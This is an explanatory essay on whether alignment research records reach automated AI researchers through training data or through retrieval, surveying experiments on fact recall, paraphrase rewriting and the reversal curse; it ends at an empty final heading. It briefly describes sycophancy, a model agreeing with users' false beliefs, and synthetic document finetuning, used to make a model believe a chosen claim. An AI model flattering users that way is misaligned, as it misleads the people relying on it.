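# Retrieved documents and training data as two ways for alignment research records to reach automated researchers

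## What are the two ways a research record can reach an automated researcher?

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction. It is built around a language model, a program that continues text, with software that lets the model search the web, write and run code, read the results and decide on a next step. Some of these agents now work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that search the literature, propose a training method, train a small model with it, receive a score and begin again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches a more ambitious research program, in which many instances of one agent work with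 human researchers to align that agent's successor.

Here, a research record means a written account of a result, method, failed approach or open question, in any form from a paper to a database entry. A dead-end record describes an approach that someone tried and that did not work. Records can influence an automated researcher through two channels. In the training channel, the record's text was in the data that developers used to train the researcher's model. In the retrieval channel, the researcher searches for the record, or someone supplies it, and the model reads it during the task.

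An invented record helps illustrate the comparison: "method M lowers sycophancy on small models but fails on large ones". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. For an automated researcher trying to reduce sycophancy in a large model, knowing this result could prevent a wasted week or prompt it to investigate why M stops working.

### How a language model comes by information

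Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. They adjust its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more likely. The record about M leaves small changes in the parameters, mixed with the changes from millions of other documents, and is not stored as a document.

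Post-training comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Several experiments on the training channel use a form of fine-tuning called synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which researchers generate many documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then train the model on them to make it believe the claim.

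Companies mostly keep the contents of their pretraining data secret. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists the data sources for its Claude models only in general terms: public text from the internet, public and private datasets, some user data, and synthetic text from other models, which the company then deduplicates and filters. A public paper about M could well be in that data, but filtering could also have removed it, and an outsider would have trouble finding out which happened.

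A model's parameters, and the knowledge stored in them, stop changing when training ends. Its training data includes nothing published after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model the company released on September 1, 2026, so a record from July could reach that model only through retrieval. A model's trained prior is what it tends to believe, propose or look for before it has read any document on the topic.

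The other source of information is the context, the text a model can read while it produces an answer, including instructions, documents and its own earlier steps. Reading this text doesn't change the model's parameters, so the content is lost when the session ends unless somebody saved it. The context of Claude Fable 5.1 holds a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words. That is enough for dozens of papers but far too little for a whole literature, so a person or system has to choose what to include.

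An automated researcher can be trained on a record and also retrieve it later. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained language models from scratch and then gave them passages to read while they answered questions. With passages from their own training data, the larger models got 72–92% of the benefit they got from passages they had never seen. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and answered general and scientific questions, so the figure may not hold for a frontier model reading alignment papers. Still, it is a reason to think retrieval can help even when the model was trained on the document.

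### Three forms of retrieval

In the simplest arrangement, a fixed program fetches documents for the model. It cuts the stored documents into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The program converts the question into a vector *q* in the same way, scores each passage *d* by the inner product *q · d*, and pastes the highest-scoring passages into the context. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of such systems, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, that cutting text at fixed lengths can break off a thought in the middle. For the record about M, this could be worse than losing the record altogether, because the agent might receive "lowers sycophancy on small models" without "fails on large ones".

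An agent can also run its own searches, deciding whether to search, what to type and when to stop. It can adjust its searches based on what it finds. For example, after finding M, it might search for tests of M on larger models.

Third, someone can give the agent a text. In Chen and colleagues' system, four "librarian" agents first write a survey of the literature, which every researcher agent reads. Each round of work starts in a fresh session, so a memory file carries forward what the agent has already tried. The same agents also search the web, and most real systems will probably mix the forms too.

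### The training channel step by step

For the record about M to have an effect through training, its text must be in the corpus, training must have retained its content in the parameters, and the content must come to mind. "Coming to mind" means here that it affects what the model writes at the moment the agent decides what to try, with no document there as a reminder. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so they multiply:

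P(effect through training) = P(in corpus) × P(retained, if in corpus) × P(comes to mind, if retained)

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.20. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing.

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in several phrasings and in both directions. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without intermediate reasoning. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce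 directly. The models had the most trouble recalling obscure facts, a category that would include most alignment records. They had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, deliberately produced the same split. They trained two copies of a small model on the same sentences about fictional countries, in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier been trained on other capitals in five formats, while the other had been trained only on plain statements. Both could complete the sentence they had trained on. Given the prompt "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on varied formats answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%.

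Both experiments tested simple facts, and in both the researchers asked for the fact. An automated researcher has to recall that M fails on large models without being asked, while planning something else, which is presumably harder.

### The retrieval channel step by step

Retrieval has four steps. The agent searches on a relevant subject, the search returns the record, the agent opens it, and the agent takes the content into account in its next decision.

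P(effect through retrieval) = P(searches) × P(returned, if it searches) × P(opened, if returned) × P(followed, if opened)

Multiplying the invented values 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 again gives about 0.20. When someone gives the agent a survey, most of the steps fall to whoever wrote the survey. If the survey includes the record, the agent only has to read and follow it.

The invented counts can be compared with real ones for literature search. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one paper it had to identify, and logged every search and every attempt to look inside a paper. With short keyword queries, the agent got the following results.

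| Event | Questions | Share of 540 |
|---|---|---|
| A search returned the right paper | 476 | 88% |
| The agent tried to look inside it | 191 | 35% |
| The agent gave the right answer | 133 | 25% |

The biggest loss came between seeing the paper in a list and opening it. When the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent still never opened it in 47% of cases. The chain of steps is a simplification, because the agent answered eight questions correctly without trying to open the paper. Improving one step also does not guarantee a better result. When Li and Zhao made the agent look inside a candidate before it could search again or answer, it made 27% more such attempts and reached the right paper on 199 questions instead of 191, but it answered 133 correctly, the same number as before.

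The 88% may also overstate how well retrieval works. The researchers had put the full text of the target papers in the searchable collection, and the results depended heavily on how the query was worded. When they told the agent to paste in the whole question, searches returned the right paper on only 207 questions.

A researcher also seldom has a description of the paper that would help. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. For 207 computer science papers, lead authors identified earlier work that had advanced their project or could have done so. Search systems then looked for that work given only the initial research question. The best similarity search placed 48% of the wanted papers in its top 20 results, while agents that could call a similarity search without limit reached 42%. The wanted papers were no closer in topic to the question than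 related papers that the lead authors had rejected, so ranking by similarity does little to separate the two groups. The record about M names sycophancy, so it would be much easier to find than a record about some other behavior that fails on large models for the same reason.

Studies disagree about which step fails most often. Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, attribute only 22.8% of search agents' failures to searches not returning the decisive evidence, and think the main problem is how agents use what they find. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, to a bad choice of search direction. Part of the gap may arise because the second study assigns each failure to the earliest point at which the run became unrecoverable. In *SearchAuditor*, missing evidence also explained a larger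 share of failures for agents that searched little (29–33%) than for those that searched a lot (16–19%).

The last step, following the record, can fail even after the model has opened the document. The model may misread the record, judge it irrelevant, or have a prior from training that contradicts it. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the document in this last case, which is called a knowledge conflict.

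### A hundred projects at once

With the invented numbers, each channel gives the record a 20% chance of affecting a given project. The channels' effects differ greatly when a hundred copies of the same model work on a hundred projects in parallel.

The first two training steps happen once, before any project begins, and every copy inherits the result. There is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance that the model retained the record, in which case it comes to mind in about 50 of the hundred projects. Otherwise it comes to mind in none. With retrieval, if the attempts are independent, the record has an effect in about 20 projects, give or take four, and the chance that all hundred miss it is below one in a billion. Both channels average 20 projects, but retrieval is much safer when a single project that notices the problem with M can warn the rest. That advantage mostly disappears when every project has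 to avoid the mistake by itself, because the average then matters more.

Real retrieval attempts are not independent. Copies of one model share the same training and may enter similar queries into the same search engine, and if they all read one survey, an omission in it affects them all. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy used the same basic approach. Those agents shared a survey and a results forum as well as a model, so shared training may not be the cause. *Explore Before Committing* compared the queries from five separate runs of an agent on the same question and found that they varied more on BrowseComp than on two other benchmarks. Some copies can therefore find a record that others miss, but the chance of this is lower than the calculation suggests. Recall also differs between projects because it depends on how each task is worded,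 but no wording can bring back a record that the model never retained.

### What counts as shaping research choices

A record shapes research choices when it changes what an automated researcher searches for, proposes, tests or abandons, compared with what the same agent would have done on the same task without the record. With the record about M, the agent might search for work on why sycophancy fixes fail at scale, propose a variant of M instead of M itself, test on a large model in the first hour instead of the last, or drop M after one bad run instead of ten.

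By this standard, the record has not influenced an agent that cites it in a write-up, even accurately, but runs M exactly as it would have anyway. Influence is harder to detect when an agent avoids M because of something it learned in training and never mentions the record, since its logs would show only that it tried something else.

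## How much of a record does training leave in the model?

A model would probably retain little of the result about method M if only one paper in its training data reported it. The paper has to pass the developer's filters, and the training run has to begin late enough to include it. The result then has to appear in the training text often enough for the model to retain it, preferably in different words. Most of the measurements come from experiments that used text about invented people, invented companies and recent news. The experiment closest to alignment research used twelve computer science papers.

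### Getting into the training data

Developers collect far more text than they use. Anthropic's filtering includes classification, in which a program sorts documents so that developers can drop unwanted ones. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, could matter a lot for a research paper. The abstract of the paper about M might appear on a preprint site, a conference page and a lab's website, and if the filter removes the extra copies, only one stays in the training data. A blog post that explains M in its author's own words would normally stay too, because its text is different.

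Models also reach users months after their training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026 and a launch date of September 8 for OpenAI's model. The gap for Claude Fable 5.1 was about two months. But a paper from February 2026 came too late for Fable 5's training data, so the Fable models could not have learned of it through training until Fable 5.1 came out in September, seven months later.

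Papers from just before the cutoff have a further disadvantage. A paper from June 2026 could be in Fable 5.1's training data, but few people would have summarized, cited or argued about it by the cutoff. Its main result would probably appear in the data far fewer times than that of an equally important paper from 2024.

### How many times a model has to see a fact

Researchers call each appearance of a fact in the training text an exposure. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models had trouble learning facts that appear in few pretraining documents. In 2024, Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts during pretraining and found that the model's knowledge of them grew a little with each exposure and partly decayed afterwards.

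Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how many times a model must see a fact in training to learn it. They wrote biographies of invented people, each giving six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. Some people appeared once, others 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 times. They mixed biographies of 20,000 people into educational web text, for a total of a billion tokens, and trained small models on the mixture from scratch. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

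The test was easy because each prompt was the beginning of a sentence pattern from the training text. But the models had only about 40 million parameters, and a frontier model probably needs fewer exposures. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, which also suggests this, although other websites repeat much of Wikipedia's content.

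Models can learn some facts from very few exposures. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts that occurred naturally in a training corpus and reports that models recalled frequent facts better but also learned about 8% of those that appeared in only one to ten passages during a stretch of training. It counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly. If only the original paper mentions M, the invented 50% chance that the model retained the record looks high, at least for small models.

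A model gains less from each additional exposure to a fact. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues mixed varied documents about 2,048 invented facts into the pretraining data. One fact was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 20 exposures to 40 helps about as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

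Seeing a fact in one language barely helps a model recall it in another. Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic and compared how much recall in one language improved when the model saw a fact in the other language rather than in the same one. Seeing it in the other language helped only 0.9% as much in a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much in one with 7 billion. An Arabic summary of the paper about M would therefore do little for an agent working in English.

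The precision of the arithmetic used in training also affects recall, and developers could easily overlook this. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can make training faster, but in Lu and Zhang's web-text experiment, 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Their loss, the average prediction error that developers usually watch, was only about 2% worse. Common words and facts dominate that average, so a model can fall behind on rare facts without much change in its loss. In a second experiment with biographies alone, Lu and Zhang's adaptation of Nvidia's published recipe for 4-bit training closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures.

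### Why one statement teaches so little

*Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem in terms of next-token prediction. Each token in a document gives the model one training example, in which it predicts that token from the text before it. The sentence "Method M fails on large models" contains one example in which "large models" is the answer, and the text before it is always "Method M fails on". An automated researcher needs the same answer in the middle of an experiment plan that looks nothing like that sentence, so the model has to generalize from a single example.

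Rewording a record gives the model more examples to learn from. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on biographies of 1,000 invented people. It answered questions much more accurately after seeing three wordings of each biography than after seeing one.

Word order in the training text also matters. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. If every text about M names the method first and the failure second, a model could correctly complete a sentence that begins with M but still not recall M when planning work that should avoid methods that fail at scale.

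Just repeating the original paper doesn't solve this. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 documents published after their models' cutoff: twelve computer science papers, twelve US court opinions and twelve medical case reports. They mixed versions of them into further pretraining for 100 steps, and every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. Some conditions included rewrites as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with settings close to those of its original pretraining. "Stated facts" are multiple-choice questions about sentences in the source, and "inferences" require the model to work out something the source does not state.

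| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewrites in other genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites in other genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Training on the original for a hundred steps raised accuracy on stated facts by only three percentage points. The model learned the wording, since it gave the missing words of a sentence a much higher probability than before. The original also raised that probability more than the rewrites alone did. But the model learned more of what it needed to answer questions from the rewrites, even though they contained the exact answer phrases less often.

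### Rewriting a document before training

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li reported that paraphrasing invented biographies raised the share of facts a model memorized from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues found in the same year that paraphrases made factual learning worse. Lee and colleagues think the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text in each training update. With small batches, their models began to overfit after about 20 repetitions of the original text, and paraphrases delayed this until about 40. Paraphrases added little with large batches, which contain more unrelated text and so already prevent overfitting. Since pretraining normally uses large batches, paraphrases of the paper about M would probably help less than a tutorial on M or a discussion of why M fails.

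The advantage of rewriting in other genres grew with model size. It was small at 1 billion parameters and largest at 32 billion, the biggest size Lee and colleagues tested. Frontier models may therefore benefit more, though nobody has shown this for alignment papers.

The rewriter doesn't have to be an exceptional model. Lee and colleagues tried eleven rewriter setups and found no relation between the rewriter's size and how much the trained model learned. The total amount of rewritten text mattered more. There seems to be a minimum size, though, because *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter rewriter produced no useful text. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings improved its accuracy by 16.6%, while repeating the source texts improved it by at most 3.5%.

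Developers already have standard ways to rewrite text in varied forms for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts for turning web pages into question-answer pairs, textbook-like passages, encyclopedia articles, condensed versions and lists. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses similar methods, although how deeply it implants a claim is a separate question. Varied training text also seems to make facts less likely to be lost in later training. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model that learned twenty facts in sequence scored 36.8% on the first nineteen when trained on varied examples and 2.9% when trained on repeated statements.

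### Adding new knowledge by training or retrieval

Retrieval usually beats plain further training by a wide margin when a finished model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on events from 2024, after the models' cutoffs. Each question was multi-hop, so answering it required combining several facts, and had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

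| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval from the articles | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The ranking was similar on an older set of science questions with eight answer options. Depending on the model and subject, scores were 34–46% without help, 34–45% after further pretraining, 60–76% with retrieval and 78–87% after supervised fine-tuning.

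The top scores for supervised fine-tuning are hard to apply to research records because the fine-tuned models had practiced on questions similar to the test questions and in the same format. Two language models each wrote questions about the same short passages on the 2024 events, and Yang and colleagues trained on one set and tested on the other. Someone who wants an agent to know about M can't write practice questions for every experiment the agent might later design.

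The result for further pretraining may be too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones. Their general settings also cut training sequences at 300 tokens, while the event passages ran to 1,000. If the limit applied to those passages, the models trained on well under half of the text.

Another comparison suggests that rewriting the training documents can close most of the gap with retrieval. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, and tested it with 468 questions about them. Training on the unmodified articles helped only modestly. The researchers then added as many as 40 rounds of rewrites in four styles (simple, encyclopedia-like, terse, and questions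 with answers). Accuracy rose steadily, until the model did about as well as when a keyword search gave it the best-matching article. Both scores were close to the model's score when it was always given the right article.

Part of that gain may come from rewrites that resembled the test. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the rewrites in the main comparison, and the trained model did worse when the rewrites weren't in a question-and-answer style. It then came close only to a weaker form of retrieval that supplied five excerpts instead of a whole article. Retrieval was also easier than it would be for an automated researcher, because the search covered only 117 articles.

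Retrieval also lowered accuracy when the retrieved text was irrelevant. When Abonizio and colleagues put retrieved news text in front of unrelated questions from seven standard tests, accuracy fell below that of nearly all the trained models. An agent that decides when to search could avoid some of this loss, but an irrelevant paper in its context may still distract it.

The benefits of training and retrieval can also add to each other. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called EntiGraph, which expands a small collection of documents into a larger and more varied synthetic one. Further pretraining on the synthetic text raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% when it couldn't consult the documents. This gain was more than 80% of the gain that retrieval gave the original model, and the trained model did even better when it could also retrieve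 documents.

### When a searchable store can replace training text

Those comparisons add a small amount of text to a finished model. Singh and colleagues studied the trade-off from the start of pretraining, with models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Their searchable stores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same source, and the models received five passages per question on nine benchmarks. Their fitted relation is:

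L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/(10N))^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L is the loss on the correct answer for a model with N parameters, D tokens of pretraining and R tokens in the store. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, which falls with diminishing returns as the model or its training data grows. The rest of the formula is the reduction due to retrieval, and Singh and colleagues fitted its constants C, δ, ζ and η separately for each benchmark. A positive δ means retrieval helps smaller models more, and a positive ζ means it helps more when a model has had less pretraining per parameter. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. The formula's predictions had an average error of 6.3% on results that were not used to fit it.

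Which models benefit most from retrieval depends on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small, lightly trained models. But it improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in large, heavily trained ones, because accuracy there depends on whether the correct answer becomes more probable than the alternatives. An automated researcher choosing between experiments is arguably closer to the multiple-choice case.

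Singh and colleagues also calculated how much extra pretraining would lower the loss as much as retrieval did. Above about five pretraining tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4), each token in the store replaced more than one token of training text. A model with 3 billion parameters passes that point after 15 billion tokens, and developers train production models far beyond it. The store becomes a good substitute because each additional training token lowers the loss by less, so matching even a small gain from retrieval takes a lot of text. The gain can be small, since the reduction in loss per token of store had mostly leveled off by 3 billion parameters.

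A store with one token per model parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. This figure doesn't show how large a library of alignment papers should be, because the stores were random samples of web text, and many different passages can help with the general questions in the benchmarks. But for the result about M, a store of any size is useless unless it contains a record of M.

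### What this means for a small literature

Lee and colleagues point out that new research lacks the explanations and discussions that surround established knowledge. This is probably a bigger problem for alignment research than for most fields. A standard technique such as reinforcement learning from human feedback has many tutorials, but a paper on a minor method might have one blog post and a few sentences in other papers. Dead ends probably get even less coverage, since few people write tutorials about methods that don't work. If exposure counts matter as much as these experiments suggest, training will tend to leave a much better record of the field's popular successes than of its failures.

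Rewriting a small literature also takes little compute. If alignment research consisted of 10,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each (invented numbers), fifty rewrites of every paper would come to 5 billion tokens. That would add only 0.05% to a training run of 10 trillion tokens, the size of the run on which Nvidia demonstrated its 4-bit recipe. Fifty exposures would also fall within the range in which Lu and Zhang's models went from rarely recalling a fact to usually recalling it.

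The main difficulty would be keeping the rewrites accurate. Zhu and colleagues warn that paraphrasing by a language model can alter facts, and they propose varying only the formatting, such as spacing and quotation marks, when that risk is too high. If a rewriter shortened the result about M to "method M lowers sycophancy", the training data could contain fifty documents recommending a method that fails on large models. The developer would also have to choose which papers get the extra exposures, because fifty versions of a weak result could easily outweigh the one paper that refutes it.

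## Does a model reason better with a record it has read or one it was trained on?

Language models usually draw inferences more reliably from a text in their context than from the same text in their training data. The difference is largest when a question reverses the order in which the training text states a fact, and it shrinks when the model can reason before answering. The evidence comes from experiments with invented facts, Wikipedia facts and artificial languages, so applying it to alignment records is an extrapolation.

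### Recalling a statement and using it

Suppose the paper about method M also reports that M fails on large models because it causes evasive answers. A model recalls this statement if it can complete the sentence or name M's side effects. But an automated researcher often needs to infer something the paper doesn't state. If the model it is working on starts giving evasive answers, the researcher has to reason back from them to M as a possible cause. Or a second paper may report that evasive answers score well on a popular sycophancy test. Together, the two papers imply that a good score on this test is weak evidence that M works, even if neither paper mentions the other.

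A model can sometimes recite information from its training data but fail to use it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on 4,096 invented codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with codes. The model could recite the codebooks, and it could encode new messages when the codebook was in context. But for some pairs, the training data included the definition and no example of encoding with it. The model almost always failed to encode messages with those pairs from memory.

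The reversal curse can keep a model from working back from an effect to a cause it learned about in training. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences giving a fictional celebrity's name before the description could not produce the name when given the description. Likewise, training on "M causes evasive answers" never requires a model to produce "M" after a mention of evasive answers. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that in a simplified one-layer model, training in one direction leaves all candidate names equally likely when the question is reversed.

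Frontier models have a milder form of the problem with Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. An agent might therefore recognize M in a list of possible causes even if it couldn't have named M without the list. The gap in recall could be wider for obscure records, because the web probably contains many well-known facts in both directions.

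### The same facts in training and in context

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two channels directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context, then tested it on conclusions that the documents implied but did not state. The facts were invented, and most used nonsense words, so the model could not already know them.

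| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name a fictional celebrity from a description | Nearly perfect in context, almost always wrong after fine-tuning |
| Reverse a comparison such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| Combine two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Much better in context, somewhat above chance after fine-tuning |
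| Reverse or combine facts about a hierarchy of 110 categories | Moderately better in context, above chance after fine-tuning |
| Infer the properties of a category from its parent category alone | Hard in both cases, with almost no advantage for context |

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. It always chose names that had appeared after a description during training, regardless of the question. An automated researcher might similarly blame evasive answers on the methods that most often followed a description of a problem in its training texts.

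Fine-tuning did better on the hierarchy because the facts supported one another. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely even if the model doesn't actually reverse the first statement. A minor method like M has few such related facts to support it.

A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on some tests, including combining statements, after fine-tuning than with the documents in context. Accuracy in context fell when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context, partly because more text interfered with the model's answers.

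Fine-tuning can also be better for learning a pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars, either as training data or in context. They then tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same grammar and equally well on strings from other grammars. Ghosh and colleagues think earlier comparisons disagreed partly because they used unequal amounts of data or too little fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the celebrity test, since recognizing a grammar is different from drawing a conclusion from a stated fact.

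Training can let a model identify a pattern that no single example reveals. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests in which a model learns the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, or where an unnamed city lies relative to other cities, and then has to identify the function or city. A model trained on hundreds of papers that each report one case might similarly notice that one family of sycophancy fixes tends to fail at scale. But the ability seems fragile, because the results varied between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages) of the same pretraining run.

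### Adding the missing conclusions to the training data

A developer can write out the conclusions that follow from the documents before training on them. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset in context and had it infer what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these additions worked far better than fine-tuning on the originals alone, and in many cases better than reading the documents in context.

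The improvement did not carry over to new facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught a model two sets of invented facts but wrote out conclusions for only one of them. The written-out conclusions gave no measurable benefit over ordinary fine-tuning on the other set. Adding "evasive answers can be a sign of M" to the training data would therefore help with M but probably not with the next method. The developer would have to process every record and guess which conclusions researchers will need.

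Ma and colleagues found a partial remedy that takes less effort. They added statements that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to training data about married couples and other pairs. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none without the added statements, even though it had not seen any of the facts reversed.

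### Changing how the model trains

Masked training hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in. For example, the model might see "___ causes evasive answers" and have to produce "M". Developers can adapt this to a next-token model by putting a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested both versions on facts that the models had seen in only one direction. Ordinary next-token training scored near 0%.

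| Facts | Masked training | Next-token training with masked copies | Either method, first-named item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods used different pretrained models for the comparisons and celebrities, so the table doesn't show which method is better. The methods work because they make the model practice producing the first-named item from the rest of the sentence, as the last column shows. Without this practice, the model never answered a reverse question correctly.

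Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the models stored each fact as a single item accessible from either end. The models' internal activity for a fact remained far from that for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other stored fact. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately. Masked training could therefore help an agent recall M from its symptoms, but these results give little reason to expect the agent to draw other conclusions about M.

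The obstacle may be how models represent names. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, got 0.0% of reversals right when they had to read and predict names made of several tokens. The same kind of network learned reversals well when each person or relation had a single internal representation. Wang and Sun suspect that a model represents the same name differently when reading it than when predicting it. They built a modified network that largely avoids this, but the design requires knowing in advance where in the network each concept appears.

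### Reasoning before answering

An automated researcher normally reasons at length before acting, which makes up for much of what it cannot do with training alone. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, showed it a few examples of how to search its own memory, and rewarded it for correct answers. When a question required combining two facts from training, the model did about as well as one with the whole dataset in context. It did nearly as well on a second set of facts, for which it had never practiced this kind of reasoning.

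Pure reversals remained difficult. In one successful case, the question described a free-diver who had swum with a mythical Kraken. The model named one fictional celebrity after another, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those that didn't fit. It recalled each fact in the direction it had learned it, so it didn't need to reverse any. But the model often checked candidates incorrectly, and its accuracy stayed well below that of a model reading the facts. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model didn't improve even with 16 attempts.

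The same strategy would be harder for a researcher trying to explain evasive answers. The celebrity dataset had only 120 names, and Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce names from it at random so that the right one could come up. The researcher has many more possible causes to consider and may never think of M.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with simple factual questions. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Extra computation helps by itself, but most of the benefit of real reasoning came from recalling related facts before answering. Answers were more likely to be wrong when the model had invented some of those facts. An agent relying on memory could therefore base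 its diagnosis on an experiment that never happened.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts from training as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers improves their recall. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions about the Wikipedia facts from nine percentage points to two. Frontier models may therefore have little trouble reversing well-documented facts, though the celebrity results suggest that a fact with a single source is harder to reverse.

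### What reading cannot supply

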